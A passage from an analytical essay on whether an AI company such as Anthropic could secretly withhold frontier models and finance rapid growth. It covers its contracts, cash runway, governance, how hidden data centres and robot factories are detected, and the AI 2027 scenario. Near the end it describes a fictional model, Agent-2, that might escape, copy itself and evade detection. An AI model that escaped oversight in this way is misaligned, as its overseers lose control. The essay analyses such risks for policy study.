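Contracts limit what a supplier can do with this power. Google cannot simply raise the price of capacity it has already sold, and if it fails to deliver, Anthropic may be able to leave the contract. A supplier has more influence when Anthropic wants something the contract doesn't cover, such as extra capacity or more time to pay. Anthropic says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. During an intelligence explosion it would want even more, probably while its suppliers wanted the chips for their own models.

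Their shareholdings give the suppliers some reason not to harm Anthropic. Amazon's stake is worth about as much as the minimum that Anthropic must pay it over ten years, so ruining Anthropic would cost Amazon a great deal. But Amazon does not gain from Anthropic's independence. It could reasonably want Anthropic to grow while remaining a customer, and it would have little reason to help Anthropic replace Amazon's cloud services.

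Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI shows that an easy exit can also be a risk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts the price at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, once all the capacity is available. After the initial periods, either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice. This would help Anthropic if its sales fell, but if SpaceXAI ended the contract, Anthropic could hardly find that much capacity elsewhere in three months.

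The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), another Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's warning that some of its providers need outside financing to buy chips and build data centres. If that money became scarce or more expensive, Anthropic might get its computing capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. A bank could therefore slow Anthropic's growth by refusing a loan to one of its suppliers, even if the bank had never dealt with Anthropic.

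Anthropic is trying to gain more control over its hardware. Its software can already spread work across Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD chips, which makes it easier to change suppliers. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, under which Anthropic leases computing capacity while other companies supply the land and electricity and run the data centres. A lease gives Anthropic a firmer claim on particular machines than an ordinary cloud contract, but Anthropic still doesn't own them. A lease is also harder to leave. Anthropic can end the SpaceXAI deal with three months' notice but must pay Broadcom's rent for the full term, so it gives up financial flexibility to get more secure access to hardware.

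Dedicated data centres also involve the company more closely with the host state, because they need grid connections. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large electricity users. Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its own data centres need. That may reduce local opposition, but regulators still set the terms on which the sites get power.

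### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have much weaker obligations to it than it has to its suppliers. According to Kahn, about 80% of its first-half revenue, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay based on usage. Many can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had yet to deliver about $10.8 billion of contracted sales. That would cover about 15% of the $70.7 billion it owes suppliers in the year to September 2027, and little more than 1% of its total commitments.

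Five customers provided 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus. Their share was about $8.3 billion, and losing even one of them might leave a noticeable gap.

For now, sales are growing fast enough to make the commitments look manageable. The Business Times reports that the revenue run rate rose by $10 billion in October to $81 billion, more than the payments due over the coming year. But Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Revenue would have to rise 27% above October's run rate to match those contracts alone. Anthropic grew by more than that in the third quarter, but it tells investors that it expects growth to slow.

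Anthropic is trying to shift some of the risk by offering discounts to customers who sign non-cancellable contracts for several years. Fixed income from these contracts could then cover some of its fixed bills. However, customers who commit to a minimum spend will probably want assurances about which models they can use, and those would be awkward to give for a company that may want to withhold future models.

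Anthropic writes in its prospectus that, to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." This strengthens the conflict between scaling and withholding access, because Anthropic, unlike Safe Superintelligence, has to keep selling something. Its financial commitments also give it a reason not to slow down alone. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but Zvi reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

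### Why the founders kept control

Anthropic relied on outside investors for money, but its seven founders kept a majority of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. They jointly hold a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of those votes no matter how many ordinary Class A shares the company issues to raise more money.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, holds a Class T share, which lets it elect four of the seven directors. According to Zvi, the founders can still overrule the Trust if they have the employees' support. Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares. ABC Color's *Anthropic eleva a 93.500 millones de dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026) reports that the technology companies in the $26 billion private sale also bought non-voting shares.

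A Los Angeles Times columnist complains in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders will have "zero voice in how the company is run". Investors do not seem to have minded much, since demand was nearly seven times the number of shares available (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Anthropic is not the only example, as Liang also kept control of DeepSeek while raising billions. If investors want the shares badly enough, a company in the scenario can therefore sell them to pay for rapid growth without letting shareholders veto its plans.

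Shareholders can still go to court. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must by law balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company. CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* explains that shareholders can sue the board for neglecting the public purpose if they own, alone or as a group, 2% of the stock or $2 million worth. At the offer price, $2 million was only about 24,000 shares. But the law protects directors who make informed and disinterested decisions, and judges have few past cases to guide them.

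The founders' votes also give them less control if the company runs out of money. Shareholders choose directors and approve mergers, so the votes protect the founders well against other investors, but shareholders cannot vote to cancel the company's debts. If Anthropic became insolvent, a bankruptcy court and creditors, including unpaid suppliers, could largely determine what happened to the business. Zvi notes that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, so lenders already see some risk of default.

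### What a listed company must disclose

Anthropic could keep its preparations for the listing only partly private. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. It kept the official version private for almost five months, but reporters obtained drafts before then. A company that wants to sell shares has to show its finances to more people, and some of them share what they learn.

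After that, disclosure followed a legal timetable. FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not present the offering to investors until 10 November, 15 days after publishing the prospectus. The June accounts would become too old on 12 November, so the company had to add its third-quarter results before setting a price. Investors therefore learned about the new operating loss and slower growth before they bought shares.

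The first public version left some important figures blank, including Anthropic's total commitments and its run rate. A company can leave such figures out of a preliminary prospectus, but it has to supply material information before selling the shares. It can permanently redact some terms, such as technical details and unit prices, from the contracts it files as attachments, but only if those terms are not material to investors and it normally treats them as confidential.

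As a listed company, Anthropic must publish audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. It must also announce certain events, such as ending a major contract outside its ordinary business, within four business days. In general, it cannot give important information to some investors without telling everyone, unless those investors agree to keep it confidential. Safe Superintelligence could show its research to NVIDIA before taking its money. Anthropic could make a similar arrangement under a confidentiality agreement, but an investor who learned something important could not lawfully trade Anthropic's shares on the stock market until the information was public.

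None of this requires Anthropic to describe every model it has built. The prospectus omits the company's capacity in gigawatts, the share that each type of chip provides, and how it divides compute between training, research and customers, so Tom's Hardware could only calculate limits from the accounts. A listed company can therefore hide capability more easily than spending. Competitors can see that Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute in a quarter, but not what it trained.

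The law limits such secrecy. A company must not mislead investors, and omitting a fact can make its other statements misleading. If Anthropic were hiding a model that was about to transform its business, it could face lawsuits for selling new shares on the basis of accounts and forecasts that left out the model. It might have to stop selling shares just when it most wanted money for more chips.

Anthropic wants to use its models to speed up AI research. Zvi describes this as its core business plan, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", and notes its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The scenario depends on this feedback loop, and Anthropic has described it in a document that officials and competitors can read. A government would therefore not need a spy or a whistleblower to learn what Anthropic is trying to do, though it might need one to learn how close the company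 is to succeeding. Financial Express reports that, according to the company, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. That figure does not show how much faster research has become, since people may still choose the experiments and check the results, and many contributions may be small.

### How long the money would last

If Anthropic stopped selling Claude and kept all its compute for its own research, its runway would again be its cash divided by its yearly payments.

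The Tech Portal reports $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The initial share sale and the private sale bring this to about $237 billion. The extra shares the banks then bought raise it to about $249 billion, before fees.

| Payments per year | Where the figure comes from | Runway with $237 billion | Runway with $249 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | $450 billion of cloud contracts over ten years | 5.3 years | 5.5 years |
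| $64 billion | $450 billion of cloud contracts over seven years | 3.7 years | 3.9 years |
| $90 billion | All $900 billion of commitments, if spread over ten years | 2.6 years | 2.8 years |

The estimates in the first two rows are too high because they leave out the Broadcom leases, and none of the three estimates accounts for uneven payments. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the first year, which would leave about $179 billion of the larger sum. If it then paid the other $380 billion due by the end of 2030 in equal monthly amounts of almost $10 billion, the cash would run out after another 18 months. In total, the cash would last about two and a half years, until the spring of 2029.

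Salaries and other costs would shorten this runway. Anthropic's operating costs other than compute were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026. Roughly $3 billion of that was for marketing and partners' fees, most of which would disappear if sales stopped. The remaining $5 billion, or $10 billion a year, includes pay in shares, which uses no cash. If the company had to pay the full $10 billion a year in cash, the runway would fall to about 2.3 years.

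Anthropic may have somewhat more to spend than these figures assume. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* gives $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets, perhaps because it counts investments that the lower figure leaves out. The extra $15 billion would pay for about two months at $90 billion a year. If the payment schedule includes the SpaceXAI contract in full, ending that contract could save up to $37 billion a year. Anthropic would also lose the contract's capacity, however, and it had stopped selling Claude so that it could use that capacity.

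Customers with unfinished contracts could sue, and so could shareholders who had bought into a fast-growing business a few months earlier. Suppliers might ask for payment in advance or refuse to sell additional capacity. Lenders would expect a default and demand much higher interest, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money. Any of these could cause a crisis well before the cash ran out. The company would have trouble hiding the decision, since millions of users would notice on the first day.

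A company that withheld only its best model would be much better off. Suppose Anthropic spent $100 billion a year, $90 billion of it on compute, and earned $40 billion a year from weaker models, about half its October run rate. It would use up $60 billion a year, so $249 billion would last just over four years. If it earned $100 billion a year from those models, it would not run out of money as long as customers kept buying them.

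Even the shortest of these runways is longer than the nine months of growth in Davidson's example, so Anthropic could probably pay for its existing compute through a software intelligence explosion that lasted a year. Industrial growth would be harder to finance. Anthropic's cash is only a quarter of the $1 trillion that Davidson's company starts with, and its suppliers already have a claim on all of it.

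### The East India Company's loan

Debt has brought a company with an army under closer state control before. By 1772 the East India Company governed Bengal, but it had spent heavily on wars, famine had devastated the province, and the company could not sell its large stocks of tea. When credit became scarce in London that year, it could not pay its debts and asked the British government for a loan.

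Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and restricted its dividends until it repaid the money. That year Parliament also passed the Regulating Act, which placed a governor-general and a council over the Company's government of Bengal and named the first people to hold those posts. The directors also had to show ministers their correspondence from India about revenue and civil and military affairs.

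The Company's soldiers could not help it in this dispute, because its directors, its creditors and the Parliament that controlled its charter were all in Britain. Parliament acted partly because of the debt and partly because reports of corruption and of the famine had already turned many members against the Company. The directors needed the loan, so they were in a poor position to refuse the terms. Parliament gained only partial control, and in 1784 it passed another act to strengthen it. A government that helped an AI company pay its compute bills could likewise ask to see its internal records and choose some of the people who ran it, whatever voting rights the founders held.

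## The Colossus data centres and the robot factories that would follow

Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) at the two Colossus data centres in and near Memphis, Tennessee. Outsiders know a lot about both sites. Researchers have measured the cooling equipment on satellite images, campaigners have counted the gas turbines from the air, and SpaceX's prospectus describes the chips. A company could keep a powerful model secret inside such a building, but it would find it much harder to hide the building or the even larger factories, mines and power stations it would need next.

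### How outsiders measured Colossus

xAI made no secret of its first site. The Memphis chamber of commerce announced in June 2024 that the company was moving into a former appliance factory. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data centre projects, reports that Colossus 1 started up in September, four months after the first mobile gas generators arrived. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a page by a research institute that monitors AI progress, the site cost about $12.9 billion and has 340 megawatts (MW) of capacity. Its chips are equivalent to 276,000 of NVIDIA's H100s, a common unit for comparing chips of different generations.

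The second site also went up quickly, partly because xAI reused existing property. Baxtel's *xAI*, a directory entry, reports that xAI paid $80 million through an affiliate, CTC Properties, for a warehouse and two neighbouring plots. It also took over the site of a former power station in Southaven, just across the state line in Mississippi, and installed gas turbines there to supply electricity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster. The same page dates each stage of construction from satellite images and other evidence.

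| Date | What outsiders could see | Compute (H100-equivalents) | Capacity | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing beside the warehouse | 0 | 0 | – |
| September 2025 | 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW; some turbines not fully connected | – | – | – |
| October 2025 | Turbines apparently connected | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | One array of large cooling fans working, another half built | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
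| June 2026 | Cooling for about 850 MW, turbines for about 900 MW | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, citing the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reported that 200 MW was running within six months of the purchase in March 2025. The images suggest it took a few weeks longer, since the cooling was in place by September but the turbines were not yet ready. Colossus 2's estimated capacity has been 946 MW since June 2026, more than the city of San Diego's average use of about 800 MW. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* placed it second, behind the 1,037 MW data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

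Cooling equipment is a good guide to a site's power capacity because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the machines that remove it stand outdoors. Researchers count the chillers and fans and estimate how much heat each can remove. Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW for an estimate of 946 MW. The error for Colossus 2 is probably smaller, because the chip numbers in SpaceX's prospectus imply at least 830 MW, close to what the cooling and the turbines could support. However, these checks are not fully independent, since the researchers knew the company's figures when they interpreted the images.

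Satellite images can also expose exaggeration. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt (1,000 MW). But 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that an image published by Epoch AI showed only 350 MW of cooling. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements differed from activity on the ground at both Colossus and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

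A thermal camera can show whether equipment is switched on, which an ordinary photograph cannot. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes xAI's turbines at Colossus 1, photographed the site from the air and counted 35 turbines, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running. The group then published thermal images in which 33 were giving off heat. Thermal surveys sometimes find less activity than claimed. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a blog post by SynMax, which sells such monitoring, describes a data centre that had supposedly started up in October 2025 but whose rooftop cooling units were still cold. A thermal image gives an almost exact count of the machines that are hot at that moment, but it is much less useful for judging how hard they are working or how many hours a day they run.

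Permits and utility records can give exact figures before anything is visible. According to Cleanview, a document from Memphis's public utility shows that by May 2025 Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. But these records show what a company has requested, which may be more than it uses, or less if it runs equipment without a permit.

None of this evidence shows what the chips are computing. When Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 from xAI in May 2026, the building looked the same from above. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, admits that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave researchers "in the dark about who uses it".

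### Meta's secret deal in Louisiana

Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to keep a data centre of similar size quiet for as long as it could. *How Meta Got Everything It Wanted*, a July 2026 New York Times investigation by Tan and Farrell, describes how Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, urgently told his revenue secretary in April 2024 to get a bill through the legislature because the state needed it for something else. The state needed it for the data centre, which Meta now calls Hyperion.

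Riegel (2025), in *How Louisiana made the deal for a Meta data center*, reconstructed the deal from interviews with 12 people involved. Meta's representatives met the electricity company Entergy in January 2024 and Governor Landry in early February. Landry knew which company they worked for, but two other officials at the February meeting, the speaker of the state's House and the acting head of its economic development agency, did not. During the spring Landry had his cabinet secretaries and several key legislators sign non-disclosure agreements. His allies then rewrote a bill about rural broadband to give tax rebates to data centres. The bill's sponsor was not allowed to know why. When the bill came before a committee in May, only one member asked what had happened to its broadband provisions.

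In July commissioners in Richland Parish, where the site is, approved tax breaks for a Delaware company called Laidley LLC, according to Moneywise's *Meta got a $3.3 billion tax break*. Meta owned Laidley, but this wasn't clear from the company's name.

The project became public because it needed electricity. Around the end of October, Entergy asked the state's regulators to let it build gas power plants with a capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts for a customer it didn't name. Entergy had blacked out parts of the hundreds of pages it filed, but Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* still reported the location, the investment of at least $5 billion and the expected number of jobs. On 19 November, Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) connected Laidley to Meta, citing a source who knew about the deal. Meta and the state officially announced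 the project on 4 December.

The confidentiality agreements therefore hid the project from the public for about nine months after Meta met the governor, and the intermediary company hid Meta's name for a few weeks longer. Neither hid much from the state's leaders, who helped arrange the secrecy. NextDraft's *Louisiana Purchase* quotes Tan and Farrell as writing that nearly everyone involved agreed to the secrecy, including a local elected official who sold 300 acres of his land for the project.

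After regulators approved the gas plants in August 2025, non-disclosure agreements still concealed how much Meta would pay for its electricity, according to *Meta's Louisiana Data Center Needs More Than Twice as Much Energy*, an Associated Press report in Mississippi Free Press. The environmental law group Earthjustice found that Beignet Investor LLC was registered in Delaware on the day of that approval and later became Laidley's parent, in an arrangement that gave private investors 80% of the holding company. The public also did not know how large the project would become. Its cost rose fivefold in less than two years, according to Lake (2026), *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*.

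Meta has used the same approach elsewhere. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, an agreement with one intermediary company barred city officials from disclosing even that the project existed, according to WPR's *4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals*. In July 2024 the city council approved a development agreement with a second intermediary, and neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data centre. The secrecy lasted more than a year. But reusing the same methods can make a company easier to identify. Hunterbrook's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* traced a project in Ohio to Meta partly because two supposedly unrelated companies had used almost identical confidentiality agreements, and partly because the same person's name appeared on corporate filings for several Meta data centres.

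Non-disclosure agreements are common in the data-centre industry, so one alone does not suggest that a company has anything unusual to hide. Quartz (2026) describes three men who offered a Kentucky doctor $10 million for his farm, 35 times what he had paid in 1988, but would not say whose money it was unless he signed a non-disclosure agreement.

### The odds of finding a hidden site

Most research on hidden data centres concerns treaties under which states would limit AI development and check on one another. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The kind of equipment used on hospitals and hotels can cool a tenth of that compute, and a hundredth fits in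 a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. This is the nearest thing to a measured detection rate, but it doesn't show that the program would always find a hidden site above 10 MW, because the sample was limited and the owners were not trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability of detecting a site that someone is actively concealing. They judge that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Colossus 2 has more than 11 times the compute of a site at the upper end.

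Chip sales also limit how large a secret data centre could be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Many of the rest are probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million unaccounted for. Colossus 2 contains at least 440,000 processors, so a secret copy would need almost half of that million. However, Epoch AI has located the buildings that house only 15% of all the chips. It searches only for large sites, so the other chips have not necessarily been hidden, but independent researchers still don't know where much of the world's AI hardware is.

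A data centre's power supply is harder to disguise than its roof. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. It notes that some naval reactors produce more than this, so a state might generate the electricity covertly, but a private company could hardly buy a reactor without its government knowing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) adds that data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips, and that records kept by the suppliers of these parts could expose an undeclared site.

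A company could try more unusual places, such as the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large data centre there might escape detection completely once it was running. Investigators would be much more likely to notice it during construction or maintenance, since few yards make the pressure vessels and only some ships can lay the power cables. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater.

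Spreading the chips over many small sites is more practical, and Baker and colleagues note that training across separate clusters is becoming more successful. To match Colossus 2, a company would need 111 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. If each site independently had a 99% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be 0.99¹¹¹, or about 33%. With sites a tenth as large, the company would need 1,112, and at the same 99% each the chance would be practically zero. Each smaller site is harder to find, so 99% may be too low, but each one also adds a lease, an electricity contract and people who know about it.

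A host state is in a better position than a foreign inspector because it controls its own airspace, can demand records from electricity companies and can send police or tax officials into a building. But it might not use these powers against a company it did not suspect. The Louisiana legislature, for example, passed a tax law for one of the largest data centres in the world, and most members did not ask who it was for.

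### From data centres to robots

AI running in a data centre can design machines, but building them takes manual work, so the company in Davidson's model has to automate that too. A robot contains motors, batteries, sensors and precision gears. Other factories make these from steel, copper and magnets, which come from mines and smelters, and every one of these sites needs electricity. If robots can do every job in this chain except one, growth will depend on how fast people can do the remaining job. A company that automated only a few factories would therefore still need human labour to operate at the scale of a national economy.

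In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | About 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
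| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

These totals make the world's robot workforce look larger than it is. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing because the machines cannot yet do much useful work. Humanoid production is growing fast, but from a tiny base. If that growth continued, output would reach 10 million a year after 9.3 doublings, or about four and a half years, but Denain and Rivière doubt that the trend will last.

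They also consider what would happen if robots could suddenly do most manual work and demand for them became almost unlimited. The first constraint they find is the supply of reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers took the world's entire supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Precision gears are far easier to make than advanced chips, so this limit should rise, but much of the growing supply chain is in China. An American company that wanted millions of robots quickly would probably have to buy from Chinese suppliers, or at least outbid Chinese customers.

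New factories also take time. A carmaker-sized plant can be ready within 6 to 9 months in China, but takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car factory takes 6 to 10 months, so it might make sense for a company to convert old car plants, as xAI did with old warehouses. Wars have sped up production. American output of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Yet the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

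If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The American labour force is about 170 million people. A robot that worked around the clock might cover three eight-hour shifts, so about 57 million robots could replace the whole labour force if they could do every job. At 10 million a year, a company that received every robot in the world would need almost six years to get that many.

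Forethought's work on an industrial explosion suggests that growth could become much faster later. In the first of its three phases, while people still do the manual work, physical output might rise about tenfold within a few years. The yearly doubling comes in the second phase, and Forethought thinks a doubling might take only weeks in the third. These are guesses about technology that doesn't exist. Denain and Rivière instead start from present factories and assume that ordinary engineers run them. They deliberately leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after people have deployed many capable robots.

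The two accounts are compatible, and together they imply that the beginning would be the slowest part. AI can speed up the design of a factory more easily than the pouring of concrete or the delivery of gears from another country. If a company had to wait even eight months for its first converted factory, it would use up almost all of the nine months that Davidson allows for nine doublings.

The early factories would also be conspicuous, perhaps more because of their workforce than their area. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of floor space, or around four square miles, which is less than the area of the Hyperion site in Louisiana. But Denain and Rivière estimate that it would take about 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, so a very large number of people would know about the project. Powering the robots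 would be a smaller problem. If each drew half a kilowatt on average, 10 million would use 5 gigawatts, about as much as five data centres like Colossus 2.

### What $1 trillion would buy

Davidson's company begins with $1 trillion of physical capital. At Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2, $35.8 billion for 946 MW, a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, and $1 trillion would pay for

$1,000 billion / $35.8 billion ≈ 28 sites.

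At the higher price of $50 billion per gigawatt that NVIDIA's Huang has quoted, it would pay for 21.

The 28 sites would contain more than 12 million processors, compared with the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and their computers would need about 26 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total demand, including cooling, at around 1.3 times that of its computers, and compares one gigawatt with the electricity use of about a million American homes. The company would therefore need about 34 gigawatts, as much as 34 million homes use. Chip makers and electricity companies would know about orders of this size long before satellites photographed the sites.

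The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the largest site would have 28 times the capacity of Colossus 2 in about three years. But the company would have spent all this money on computers alone, and it would still have no factories to make robots or their parts.

### Seen but not stopped

Detection matters little if nobody acts on it. xAI's opponents published the number of turbines at Colossus 1 and thermal images of them running, but the data centre kept operating. Although the county government might have shut the site down, its health department approved part of it in July 2025 by giving xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

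Louisiana's leaders changed the tax law for Meta's project, promised to build roads, and arranged a lease when they found they could not legally sell the land without a public auction. Foster Campbell, a member of the Public Service Commission, was usually sceptical of new power plants but called this project a "godsend" for one of the poorest parts of the state. In the official announcement, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, the head of a regional business group looked forward to more data centres.

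A company in the scenario could build robot factories with the same support. It would not need to lie about their purpose, since it could sell the robots, and governors would compete for the jobs and tax revenue. A false purpose would be riskier. Baker and colleagues remark that inspectors might be suspicious of a large AI company that claimed to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Training AI models and making robots are ordinary explanations for very large sites, and they would remain true even if the company also had plans it did not mention. By the time officials worried about the company's power, they might be relying on its products and taxes.

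But publicity can also stop a project, and the companies behave as if they know this. Landry defended the secrecy by saying that "people have used the word transparency to basically kill deals like this". The Texas Tribune reports that Hood County rejected a developer's plan because it lacked information about the water supply, and that the developer sued. After a secretive project in Ohio became public, a state representative introduced a bill to ban confidentiality agreements for local elected leaders. The opponents in these cases were mostly worried about water, electricity bills and farmland, so their success is weak evidence of whether a national government would act against a company that was becoming too powerful. Their success does explain why a company would want to sign its contracts before anyone could object.

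Local approval also leaves the state with ways to act later. Louisiana's land deal with Meta lets the state take land back if the company does not invest enough. Hyperion depends on gas plants owned by Entergy, which needs regulators' permission to build and charge for them. The turbines in Southaven give SpaceXAI more independence from the grid, but they still need a permit and a supply of gas.

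Foreign states can see these sites too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. A company with visible factories would need its host state to protect them, at least until it could defend them itself.

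The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of a huge industrial effort with visible sites and a secret purpose. At its peak it employed about 130,000 people, which is within the range of workers that Denain and Rivière's estimates imply for building 10 million humanoids a year. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, grew from farmland into a town of about 75,000. Neighbours could see the construction and the trains full of material going in, but very few people knew what the factories were for, and most of the workers didn't know either.

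The US government managed this with wartime powers. The army took the land by compulsory purchase, gave some families only weeks to leave, and had priority for scarce materials. The money came from military budgets, and most members of Congress approved it without knowing about the project. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, and in 1943 the Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy. Workers who talked could go to prison. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman began asking about one of the sites, the Secretary of War persuaded him to stop.

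A company has no comparable powers. It can sue an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but it cannot censor Axios or tell a Senate committee to drop an investigation. It could get some of this protection by working on a classified government project, but then officials would know what the factories were for. Wartime secrecy also failed to keep the bomb secret from the government's most important rival. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test.

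## Two written scenarios that order the conditions differently

A company without a government's wartime powers might still avoid some of these conflicts through timing. It could hide its best model while that model does research, and build factories only once it has nothing left to hide. Two written scenarios describe such sequences, but in different orders. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the company accepts government control before anyone builds a robot factory. In Ajeya Cotra's 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, the company can threaten the state before it has much industry.

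### What OpenBrain sells and what it keeps

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors follow a fictional American company called OpenBrain from 2025 until it is close to superintelligence in late 2027. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In October 2027 the story splits into one ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing and another in which it slows down. Because this forecast is a story, it can show that a sequence of events is coherent but not that it is likely.

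| Model | OpenBrain uses it internally | The public can buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Before late 2025 | By late 2025 |
| Agent-1 | From late 2025 | From early 2026, after rivals match Agent-0 |
| Agent-1-mini | – | From late 2026, at a tenth of Agent-1's cost |
| Agent-2 | From January 2027 | No |
| Agent-3 | From March 2027 | No, though close allies get limited access in August |
| Agent-3-mini | – | From July 2027 |
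| Agent-4 | From September 2027 | No |
| Agent-5 (racing ending only) | From November 2027 | From mid-2028 |

OpenBrain always has something to sell, but from January 2027 until the story splits, it never sells its best model. Its safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other computers and avoid detection. Kokotajlo and colleagues hint that this risk is partly a pretext for withholding the model, since OpenBrain mainly wants it for its own research. Agent-2 triples the speed at which the company improves its algorithms. By June, Agent-3 makes that work ten times as fast as it would be without AI, and by September, Agent-4 makes it about 50 times as fast.

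In July 2027 other American companies release systems that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. This competition forces OpenBrain to release Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but far better than its rivals' products. OpenBrain therefore has secrecy and revenue at the same time, rather than alternating between them, because it sells one model and keeps another to itself, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026. But it has to start selling a better model well within a year each time.

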